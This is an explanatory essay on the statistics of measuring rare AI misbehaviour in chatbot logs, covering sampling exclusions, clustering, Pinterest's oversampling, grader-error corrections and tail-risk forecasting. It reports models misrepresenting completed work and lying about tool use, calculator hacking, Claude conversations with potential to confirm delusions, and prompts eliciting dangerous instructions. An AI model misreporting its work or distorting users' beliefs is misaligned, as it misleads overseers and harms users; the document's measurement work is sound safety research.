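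The case is clearer for dishonesty about work. A model can falsely claim to have read a file only if somebody has given it one, and it has the most opportunity to misreport a test or a finished task when it works as an agent. Excluding attachments, Codex and the API removes many of these opportunities, so the published rates for lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work are likely to be too low for the model's use as a whole. OpenAI's internal coding data support this. The nine mostly dishonesty-related categories add up to about 1.1% of GPT-5.4's chat replies. In the simulation of internal Codex tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised a low-severity flag, often for overstated confidence or success, on 19.5% of tasks for Sol and 13.6% for Astra. The ratio between these figures is not meaningful because the models, monitors and units all differ, but different definitions alone are unlikely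 to explain such a wide gap.

Suppose the exclusions remove a fifth of all replies, and the model lies about tools five times as often in those replies as in the rest. The rate in the slice is 207 per 100,000, so the rate in the excluded replies would be 1,035 and the true overall rate 373. The coverage error would be 0.2 × (207 − 1,035), or about −166 per 100,000. The standard error from sampling 700,000 replies, roughly the size of the GPT-5.4 sample, is only about 5 per 100,000.

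The check after release can't reveal any of this, because the researchers apply the same exclusions to the real traffic. So a forecast can match the measured rate exactly while both miss the same conversations. Attachments look like the easiest gap to close, since the obstacle is technical, while the other exclusions mostly involve privacy or contracts. But in July, OpenAI was still leaving out conversations that mix text with other media.

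Privacy protection can also affect how the remaining conversations are graded. The pipeline removes identifying details before grading, and OpenAI suspects that this caused some responses to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts, possibly more often for one model than for another. Correcting grading errors is a separate problem from sampling.

Outsiders cannot sample these logs, although Williams and colleagues found that replaying WildChat, a public collection of volunteered conversations, gave rougher but informative forecasts.

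### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a model fails catastrophically in one of every ten million conversations. The chance that a uniform sample of a million conversations contains no such failures is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90%. In most of the remaining cases the sample contains exactly one, which gives an estimated rate of one in a million, ten times too high. By the rule of three, a sample needs about thirty million conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A service with ten million conversations a day would produce about one such failure a day.

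OpenAI says the practical lower limit of its experiments is one case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average, but 37% of such samples contain none. For those samples, the smoothing formula would return 0.25 per 100,000, which depends only on the sample size.

Misbehaviour that nobody has named yet is even harder to measure, because somebody has to notice it before a grader can count it. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. With a sample of 700,000, these assumptions let them rule out new types of misaligned behaviour that occur in more than about one in 35,000 replies. For a known behaviour with no cases in the same sample, the rule of three would give a limit of one in 233,000. The audit found nothing new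 in GPT-5.4. The evidence that the audit works comes from a retrospective run on GPT-5.1, where it would have caught calculator hacking before release. But this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the audit finds everything that occurs ten times.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, which would make rarer failures measurable. This would not help with failures that depend on new product features. For example, if OpenAI gives a model access to people's bank accounts in March, conversations sampled from December will not include requests to move money.

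## Rates per message, per conversation and per user: distress and disempowerment in chatbot logs

OpenAI's forecasts for its GPT-5 models counted replies. For wellbeing, the number of people affected may matter more, and per-message and per-user rates can differ widely even in the same logs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both rates for three kinds of distress among ChatGPT users. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published shares, assuming the average user sends 26 messages a week.

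| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Share of users if flags were independent | Flagged messages per flagged user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.26% | 3.7 |
| Suicidal thinking or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.3% | 8.6 |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.77% | 5.1 |

The figure of 26 comes from OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which reports that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, an average of 25.7 each.

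If each message had the same independent chance p of being flagged, a user who sends m messages would have at least one flagged message with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. For suicidal thinking, p is 0.05%, so if each user sent 25.7 messages, about 1.3% of users would have at least one flagged message. OpenAI's figure is 0.15%, about a ninth of that, so the flagged messages must come from far fewer people. Dividing the average number of flagged messages across all users (0.0005 × 25.7) by the share of users flagged (0.0015) gives an average of 8.6 flagged messages per flagged user.

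That number is too high, because the two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. Applying either definition to both shares would lower the average. The other two rows each use one definition for both shares, and they also show clustering. The psychosis row is imprecise because of rounding. A published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the average could lie between 1.7 and 5.9 messages. If flagged messages occurred independently, the average would be almost exactly 1. A change in usage between July and October is unlikely to explain the difference, because the average user would have had to go from 26 messages a week to 7.

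The share of users who show a behaviour also depends on the period measured. OpenAI published only a weekly figure for signs of emotional reliance, 0.15% of users. The share over a year would still be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, but would approach 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if different people did each week. The Decoder, a technology news site, multiplied the weekly figure by about 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people, which includes anyone the grader flagged by mistake.

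### Heavy users in a sample of messages

When every message has the same chance of selection, people appear in the sample in proportion to how many messages they send. In *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (2024), 18 of the 214 students who used a course chatbot sent more than half of the messages, so a uniform sample of those messages would mostly come from 8% of the students.

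This matters because heavy and light users behave differently. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot who were active on different numbers of days in 2024. The more active users wrote longer sentences and brought more complex and more professional tasks. Individuals changed little over the six months, so heavy users mostly differed from the start. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode showed emotional cues more often than randomly chosen voice users, in some categories more than twice as often. Over-representing heavy users would therefore raise the estimated rate of emotional use in ChatGPT's voice mode, but it could lower the estimate for a product whose heavy users mostly bring work tasks.

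Suppose a service has 900 light users, who each send 10 messages in a week, and 100 heavy users, who each send 210. A grader looks for signs of emotional reliance.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Messages | 9,000 | 21,000 | 30,000 |
| Flagged messages | 9 | 210 | 219 |
| Share of messages flagged | 0.1% | 1% | 0.73% |
| Users with at least one flag, if flags are independent | 1% | 88% | 9.7% |

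A uniform sample of messages estimates the per-message rate of 0.73%. To estimate the rate for the average user, the analyst can use the Hájek estimator, weighting each sampled message by one over the number of messages its sender wrote that week. This gives 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.19%. The company needs only a count of each account's messages that week.

Weighting single messages cannot produce the 9.7%, because one message does not show whether its sender wrote a flagged message on another day. The analyst has to sample users and grade everything they wrote in the week. If the users are chosen by sampling messages, each user again needs a weight of one over their number of messages, since people who write more are more likely to be chosen.

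Hicke and Tomlinson drew two samples for this reason. To track overall traffic, they took about 1,000 random conversations from each day. To study behaviour by user, they took all the conversations of 11,905 people, choosing about 250 people from each level of activity, from one active day up to 50 or more. A simple random sample would have contained very few heavy users. They then averaged within each day, across each person's days, and across the people in a group, so that people with more activity did not count more. An average over all Copilot users would also require weighting each level by the number of users at that level.

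Even a rate for the average user can hide how unevenly a behaviour is spread. Phang and colleagues calculated the share of conversations that contained a given cue for each of about 6,000 heavy voice users. For most cues, the majority of users were below 1%, while a few were above 50%.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the conversation as their unit. They studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for signs that it could be "disempowering" its users by leading them to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely show what a user values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each harm rather than the harm itself.

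They drew 1,499,397 random conversations from consumer traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, along with those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates:

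| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Both the rates and the ranking of the three kinds of disempowerment depend on the severity level. Action distortion, in which people hand over personal decisions or have the model script their messages, is the most common kind at the moderate level but the rarest at the severe level, so reporting only severe cases would make it look like the smallest problem.

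The denominator is all 1.5 million conversations, including those the screen discarded, which is right for a rate across Claude's consumer use. Dividing by only the 110,233 conversations the screen kept would raise the rate of severe reality distortion from 0.076% to about 1%.

However, a discarded conversation can never count as a case. The researchers tested the screen on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. It discarded 11.7% of those that the full grader considered moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential. If it wrongly discarded the same share of such conversations in the main sample, the true rates would be about 13% higher. The test set differed from ordinary traffic, though, since the screen discarded 78% of it and 93% of the main sample. Nearly 1.39 million conversations in the main sample went ungraded. If one in every 10,000 of them were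 a severe case of reality distortion, that would add about 139 to the roughly 1,140 that the grader found, which would not change the overall conclusion.

Conversation length also affects the rates. The severe level of action distortion requires a user to hand over many decisions in several areas of life, which is hard to do in three messages. If people spread the same requests over ten short conversations, the grader could rate all ten as mild. OpenAI has also noted that some risks become clear only over time, through subtle signals in different messages. But Phang and colleagues warn that long conversations are more prone to false alarms when a single flagged message is enough to count the whole conversation as positive. If the classifier wrongly flags one message in a thousand, a 10-message conversation has a 1% chance of being wrongly counted and a 200-message conversation has an 18%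 chance.

Sharma and colleagues did not link conversations by user, so we can't tell from their rates how many people were affected. If people average ten conversations a week, severe reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations could mean that 0.76% of users have one such conversation in a week, or that 0.076% of users have it in every conversation. The second possibility would suggest a smaller group in serious trouble.

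### What clustering does to the margin of error

Clustering can also make an estimate less precise than it looks. Suppose an analyst samples users and grades m messages from each. Let ρ, the intraclass correlation, measure how alike two messages from the same user are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than messages from different users, and 1 if all of a user's messages get the same label. If each label has variance σ², the sum of one user's m labels has variance

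mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term is the variance of m independent messages, and the second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of messages that share an author. The factor D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, a term Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. With n clustered messages, we have only as much information as n/D independent messages would give, and the confidence interval is √D times as wide as it would be for n independent messages.

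OpenAI's figures for emotional reliance give a rough estimate of ρ. When only a small group of users shows a rare sign, ρ is close to the share of that group's messages that show it. If the flagged users write as much as everyone else, this share is 0.03/0.15, or 0.2. Grading a full week of messages, 25.7 per user, then gives a design effect of 1 + 24.7 × 0.2 = 5.9, so the interval should be 2.4 times as wide as the one from the usual formula.

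In a sample of 10,000 users and 257,000 messages, the grader would flag about 77 messages on average. Treating these messages as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.023% to 0.037% for the share of messages flagged. But they come from only about 15 people, and one more or one fewer such person would change the count by about five. Allowing for this widens the interval to roughly 0.014% to 0.046%. Grading more messages from the same 10,000 users would narrow the interval much less than adding new users.

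The correction is unnecessary when the analyst draws messages at random from the whole week instead of drawing users. The ordinary formula is then correct for the share of that week's messages that show the behaviour, because a random draw rarely picks many messages from one person unless the sample is a large part of the traffic.

Sharma and colleagues drew conversations in this way and report that a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of them (Wilson interval 0.045% to 0.052%). The interval is a sound measure of sampling error for one week in December. It is too narrow for Claude's users in general, or for the following week, because a different set of people would bring a different number of intense cases. The size of the correction depends on how many sampled conversations came from the same person. With two per person and ρ at 0.2, the interval would need to be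 only about 10% wider. The interval also excludes errors by the screen and the grader, which are probably a larger source of uncertainty.

### The user's state and the model's reply

A person who mentions suicide to a chatbot has not been failed by it. OpenAI's shares of users and messages describe the state people are in, and say nothing about how ChatGPT answered them. The rate of bad answers to people in distress is a product:

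rate of distress with a bad reply = rate of distress × rate of bad replies given distress

The second factor describes the model, and OpenAI reported only how much this factor had changed in live traffic. In difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, the updated model's replies fell short of OpenAI's guidelines 65% less often than those of the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The reduction was also 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance.

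A 65% fall in the rate of poor replies could be from 30% to 10.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 0.05% of 18 billion weekly messages show signs of suicidal thinking, that is 9 million messages a week. The first fall would leave about 945,000 poor replies to those messages each week, and the second about 31,500.

OpenAI did publish absolute rates for tests that use conversations chosen because models tend to handle them badly. On the test for psychosis and related symptoms, the share of failing replies dropped from 73% to 8%. OpenAI cautions that these error rates do not represent average traffic. The failure rate also fell more on this test (by 89%) than in live use (by 65%).

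The unit also matters when measuring failures. If 5% of replies to messages showing signs of emotional reliance are poor, and failures are independent, a user who sends five such messages in a week has a 23% chance of getting at least one poor reply. However, failures are unlikely to be independent. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in longer conversations, which would concentrate failures among the people who talk to it most.

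Anthropic's rates combine how often users bring Claude a situation with how Claude responds to it. Severe reality distortion covers fabricated information as well as confirmed delusions. For the delusions, a low rate could mean that Claude usually resists them or that few users bring it any. The breakdown by topic helps a little to separate the two factors. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of traffic. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if Claude responded to questions about relationships as before. The 8% still depends on both how often users ask Claude to judge a partner and how often it does so. Separating these would require counting all the conversations in which users asked, including those where Claude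 turned the question back to them.

The same problem affects the study's evidence of a trend. Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common. It also rose within the topics where it was already most frequent, so a change in topics cannot fully explain the increase. But users choose which conversations to rate. As models improved, people may have sent fewer complaints about simple errors, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of the sample.

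### What the companies disclosed

The main objection to OpenAI's prevalence figures is that nobody outside the company can judge their precision. OpenAI published no sample size, sampling method or margin of error, so a reader cannot tell whether the figure of 0.07% of users is based on fifty flagged accounts or fifty thousand. The Decoder points out that OpenAI is under intense pressure to grow and to turn users into paying customers. That pressure is a reason to want figures that others can check, though it is not evidence that OpenAI's are wrong.

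OpenAI gave more detail about its clinical reviews. Experts compared replies from GPT-5 with those from the older GPT-4o on 507 to 677 items per category, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5. The experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also called its prevalence figures initial estimates that might change materially, and warned that later measurements might not be comparable. A lower figure next year could therefore reflect a new definition of distress rather than a real decline.

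Anthropic disclosed much more, including the sample size, the dates, the share of traffic handled by each model, and the full grading instructions. It also published a comparison of the grader with a human, in which the two chose the same severity level in 74% of 350 ratings of 50 conversations. Another developer could apply the same instructions to its own logs. Outsiders still cannot reproduce Anthropic's sample, and Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their rates as precise estimates.

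OpenAI's account omits how many users and messages it sampled, how many it flagged, and what share of the replies to flagged messages were inadequate. Privacy justifies withholding the conversations, but the company could publish these numbers without revealing anything that a user wrote.

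## Oversampling rare cases and correcting for it: prevalence measurement on a content platform

Uniform samples seldom contain the rarest failures, so OpenAI's researchers suggested oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for it afterwards. Pinterest, where people save and share images and videos called Pins, has used this method daily for over a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The actual rates are confidential, so the paper reports relative gains and tests the method on simulated data.

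Their unit is a view. Prevalence on a given day is the share of all views that went to violating Pins:

prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ ÷ Σ Cⱼ, both summed over every Pin that anyone saw that day

Here Cⱼ is the number of views of Pin j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the Pin breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. Pinterest gets Cⱼ from its logs, but it has to label a Pin to learn Yⱼ, and each day it can label only 10,000 to 100,000 Pins per policy, out of tens of millions.

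### Drawing the daily sample

Pinterest's safety models have already given most Pins a risk score, sⱼ. Statisticians call this auxiliary information, meaning something known about the units before the draw. Pinterest combines it with the number of views to give each Pin a weight:

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

Each draw picks Pin j with probability pⱼ, its weight divided by the sum of all weights. This is sampling with probability proportional to size, a standard design for populations where some units matter much more than others. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the draw. Pinterest sets both to 1, so "size" is roughly views times risk. The small constant ε keeps every Pin's chance of being drawn above zero, and Pins without a risk score get a typical score, such as the day's median.

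For example, a Pin with 10,000 views and a risk score of 0.02 has a weight of about 200. A Pin with 1,000 views and a score of 0.8 has a weight of about 800, so each draw is four times as likely to pick the second Pin, although it had a tenth of the views.

The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator corrects for this preference. For m draws with replacement,

estimated total = (1/m) × Σ zᵢ/pᵢ, summed over the draws

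where zᵢ is the quantity of interest for the Pin picked on draw i, here its violating views. A draw picks Pin j with probability pⱼ and then contributes zⱼ/pⱼ, so on average it contributes Σ pⱼ × zⱼ/pⱼ = Σ zⱼ, the true total. Horvitz–Thompson divides by a unit's chance of entering the sample at all. Hansen–Hurwitz divides by its chance on a single draw, and counts a unit twice if two draws pick it. Pinterest estimates violating views and total views in this way and divides the first by the second.

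With Pinterest's settings, the views cancel out of this ratio and each draw counts in proportion to 1/sⱼ. The low-risk Pin in the example counts as 50 and the high-risk Pin as 1.25. The estimated prevalence is the sum of these numbers over the violating Pins in the sample, divided by their sum over all sampled Pins.

To avoid holding tens of millions of Pins in memory, Pinterest uses weighted reservoir sampling, which goes through them once. For each Pin, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1, computes the key −ln(U)/wⱼ, and keeps the Pin only if its key is among the m smallest so far. A Pin with twice the weight gets a key half as large on average, so it is more likely to be kept. No Pin can enter the sample twice, so the with-replacement formula no longer holds exactly. Pinterest therefore stores the largest key in the sample, τ, so that it can approximate each Pin's inclusion probability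 as 1 − exp(−wⱼτ) and compute a Hájek estimate. Dobi and colleagues found that the two approaches give similar answers in large populations.

### What the risk scores gain

Sampling with risk scores raised the share of violating Pins in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. In the simulation, which used a population of 300,000 items with about 0.5% violations, setting γ to 1 instead of 0 raised the share of violations in a sample of 10,000 from 0.5% to 1.9%. It also narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, about as much as labelling 3.4 times as many items would have. However, the simulation also shows that finding more violations does not guarantee a more precise estimate.

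With γ at 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1, and wider than with no risk scores. At that setting, a violating item with a score of 0.1 counts 6,561 times as much as one with a score of 0.9, so a single draw can dominate the estimate. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest γ that yields enough violations. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes another precaution, dividing the items into strata and favouring risky ones only within each stratum, so that badly calibrated scores do less damage.

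Outdated scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. When the researchers made the simulated scores much worse at separating violations from other items, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval widened by 63%.

### The same method in a model's logs

Suppose a log holds 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 show some behaviour. A classifier flags 5,000 conversations, including 80 of the 100, and the developer can grade at most 10,000 carefully.

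When the behaviour is rare, each case adds about (1 − π)/π to the variance of the estimated total, where π is the probability that the case is sampled. In a uniform sample of 10,000, π is 0.01 and each of the 100 cases adds 99. The variance is 9,900 and the standard deviation is about 100 cases, as large as the true total.

The developer could instead grade all 5,000 flagged conversations and a random 5,000 of the other 995,000. The 80 flagged cases add nothing to the variance, because the sample always includes them. Each unflagged conversation in the sample represents 199, so each of the 20 cases the classifier missed adds 198 to the variance, for a total of 3,960 and a standard deviation of 63. If the classifier had caught 98 of the 100 cases, only two would add to the variance, and the standard deviation would be 20.

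These standard deviations make the estimates look more reliable than they are. About 90% of the time, the unflagged half of the sample contains none of the 20 missed cases, and the estimate is 80. Most of the rest of the time it contains one, and the estimate is 279. The estimates average 100 across samples, but no single sample gives that figure. When the sample contains no missed cases, the usual variance formula also gives zero, as if the total were certainly 80. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 5,000 unflagged conversations is still consistent with up to 597 among all the unflagged conversations, so the range should be 80 to 677. With the better classifier, it would usually be 98 to 695. The developer therefore can't tell from one such sample whether its classifier is good enough to reduce the standard deviation to 20.

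Combining several months of samples would help, as would a score that also ranks the unflagged conversations. Suppose the riskiest 50,000 of them contain 16 of the 20 missed cases. The allocation rule from Neyman's 1934 paper makes each stratum's sample proportional to its size times the standard deviation within it. Graders would then label about 1,600 of the 50,000 and 3,400 of the remaining 945,000, which lowers the standard deviation of the estimate from 63 to 40. The lower-risk stratum still gets more of the labels because it is much larger.

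### Why every unit needs some chance

A sample of unflagged conversations is needed even though grading 5,000 of them usually turns up nothing. Without it, the developer would count 80 cases among the flagged conversations, with no sampling error, but would always miss the other 20. If users changed their phrasing and the classifier caught only 50 of 100 cases the next month, the count would fall from 80 to 50 and the model would appear to have improved.

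*Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (Zeng, 2026) analyses the same mistake in financial data, where firms save bandwidth by keeping only the securities with the most outstanding contracts. If the discarded values have no known limits, the average over the whole market could be anything. A yes-or-no label can only count as 0 or 1, but with 995,000 conversations ungraded, the total could still be anywhere from 80 to 995,080. A cut-off can be more accurate than a random sample, as it was at most retention rates in Zeng's data from Hong Kong, where a few securities dominate the market, but nobody could have known this from the retained data alone.

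The screening step in Anthropic's study of disempowerment was a cut-off of this kind. Grading a random 5,000 of the 1.39 million discarded conversations would have tested the cut-off directly. But even if none of the 5,000 had been a severe case of reality distortion, by the rule of three there could still have been up to about 830 such cases among all the discarded conversations, compared with the roughly 1,140 that the study found.

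### When the grader makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the grader makes no errors. Pinterest's grader is a general-purpose AI model that receives a Pin's images and text along with the written policy, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. It labels about 15 times faster than human reviewers and costs less than a tenth as much. Before Pinterest adopts a new metric, the prevalence based on AI labels must be close to the prevalence based on majority votes of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people still check a random part of each sample.

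Switching the AI model used as a grader could look like a change in prevalence, because models differ in recall, the share of true cases that a grader catches. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single human reviewer on a test set labelled by policy experts. In one policy area, the models' recall ranged from 14 percentage points below the reviewer's to 4 points above. The single reviewer was an imperfect baseline, since a majority of three reviewers did better.

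For rare behaviours, false alarms do more damage than missed cases. Let θ be the true rate, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent units that the grader wrongly counts as cases. Then

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If the true rate is 0.01% and the grader has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the grader finds 90 of the 100 cases in the log of a million conversations and adds about 1,000 false alarms. The measured rate is then about 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. If the behaviour became twice as common, the measured rate would rise by only 8%.

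Oversampling does not solve this, because false alarms get the same weights as real cases. Five false alarms among the 5,000 unflagged conversations would raise the estimated number of cases by 995.

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that solves the equation above for the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

For the example, this gives (0.109% − 0.1%) ÷ 0.899 = 0.01%, which is exactly right. But in practice somebody has to estimate r and f by comparing the grader's labels with human ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the resulting uncertainty. It is based on this variance:

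variance of θ ≈ [variance of measured rate + (1 − θ)² × variance of f + θ² × variance of r] ÷ (r − f)²

When θ is tiny, uncertainty about recall adds almost nothing to the uncertainty of the corrected rate, but uncertainty about the false-positive rate f still counts almost fully. Suppose people check 10,000 innocent conversations and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10. The standard error of f is then 0.032%, and that of the corrected rate is 0.035%, three and a half times the true rate. Reducing the corrected rate's standard error to a quarter of the true rate would require checking about two million conversations, twice as many as the log contains.

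The corrected rate can be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates for one dataset fell below zero, because one of the grader's error rates had been estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero, which avoids an impossible number but makes the behaviour look absent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when r is close to f, since the grader then flags units without the behaviour almost as often as units with it. If the grader flags nothing, there is nothing to correct, as happened in part of *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions.

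Pinterest normally uses the uncorrected rate and applies the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. This threshold is sensible but hard to verify for rare violations. If the measured rate is 0.1%, showing that the false-positive rate is below the 0.01% threshold requires checking about 30,000 non-violating Pins and finding no false positives. Pinterest keeps both the rates and the labeller's quality for each policy confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which policies need the correction.

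### Prediction-powered and active inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's average error without estimating r and f separately. Like the model-assisted estimators of survey statistics, it starts from the rate given by the AI grades over the whole log, then subtracts the average amount by which the AI grades exceed the human grades in a random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. The paper also examines PPI++, a version that multiplies the AI grades by a factor λ chosen to minimise the variance, so that a poor grader has little influence.

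Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the chance of human grading vary:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ [gᵢ + (Yᵢ − gᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ], summed over all N conversations

Here gᵢ is the AI grade for conversation i, Yᵢ is the human grade, and ξᵢ is 1 if a person graded the conversation and 0 otherwise. Active inference sets πᵢ higher where the AI model is less certain. If πᵢ is the same for every conversation, the formula reduces to prediction-powered inference.

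The table compares the methods on the log of a million conversations, 100 of which are cases. The AI grader grades the whole log with the error rates above, and people grade 10,000 conversations without error.

| Method | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone, uniform sample | 100 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with recall already known | 350 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 320 |
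| PPI++ | 96 |
| People check all 1,090 AI-flagged conversations and 8,910 others | 33 |

Two of the corrections are worse than ignoring the AI grades. A uniform sample of 10,000 contains about ten of the false alarms, give or take three, and prediction-powered inference counts each one as 100. PPI++ avoids most of this by setting λ to about 0.08, which nearly discards the AI grades. The last design is an extreme form of active inference. Because people check everything the grader flagged, its false alarms add reading time but no variance, which comes only from its ten missed cases. The estimate is usually 90 but occasionally jumps to about 200, so the rule of three is still needed to estimate its uncertainty. Human errors would also matter, since one human false alarm among the 8,910 would count as 112 cases.

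Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its larger variance, because it stays unbiased when the behaviour is more common in the labelled examples than in the log. A developer could therefore use a test set that is rich in known cases. This works only if the grader's error rates are the same on the test set as in the log, but people often build test sets from difficult examples. On Pinterest's expert-labelled set, the models' false-positive rates differed by as much as seven percentage points in one policy area. If that difference held for ordinary Pins, it would be much larger than the prevalence of any rare violation. Dobi and colleagues are right to estimate the error rates from a random part of the daily sample instead.

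Zrnic and Candès report that active inference can use over 80% fewer labels than classical methods. The reduction depends on how well the AI model's uncertainty predicts its errors. When the model is confident but wrong about a conversation, that conversation is unlikely to be sampled but gets a large weight if it is. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) try to reduce this risk by learning the sampling rule from data.

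Zrnic and Candès also use Poisson sampling, so the number of units that people must grade varies. In October 2026, *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* presented a version that fixes this number with conditional Poisson sampling. In principle, the software adjusts the probabilities so that each unit keeps its intended chance of selection, then repeats the independent draws until the sample has the planned size. Fixing the size also removes some variance. If the AI grades are too high on average, each extra unit in the sample pulls the estimate down, so a varying sample size makes the estimate less stable. In a simulation with biased predictions, fixing the size cut the typical error by 30%, but it made little difference when the predictions were well calibrated.

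Using a bad predictor to choose units can still produce larger errors than choosing them uniformly. The researchers distorted a predictor of survey respondents' approval of Donald Trump until it put his approval at 65% when the true figure was 30%. The fixed-size method's typical error was then 86% larger than a simple random sample's. The method's theoretical guarantees also assume large samples and selection chances well above zero, so they are of little use when one missed case can double the estimate.

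### Forecasting rates too low to observe

If no case has occurred yet, there is nothing to oversample. Some researchers instead estimate the probability that a model will misbehave in response to a particular prompt, because a prompt that has produced a hundred good replies may still produce a bad one in ten thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this probability the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small set of prompts to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

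Their method assumes that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of eliciting the behaviour, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 1 in 10² for 10,000 prompts and 1 in 10 for 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest values in the small set.

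Forecasts for the most dangerous prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 were off by a factor of about 50 on average, though 72% were within a factor of ten. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful reply to as many as 500,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Errors of this size might be tolerable when deciding whether a failure is likely at all, but they are too large for estimating prevalence. Most of the test prompts came from an AI model told to seek instructions for making dangerous substances, and most tests counted only one exact sentence or keyword as harmful. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt.

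Jones and colleagues relied on exact wordings because measuring each elicitation probability by sampling takes many replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed with importance sampling, which applies the logic of Hansen–Hurwitz to replies. They alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample replies from it, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This can estimate a harmful-reply probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, and it matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The unsafe version must have some chance of producing any reply the original could give, just as every conversation in a log needs some chance of selection. Angell and colleagues can guarantee this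 by mixing the original model into the unsafe one.

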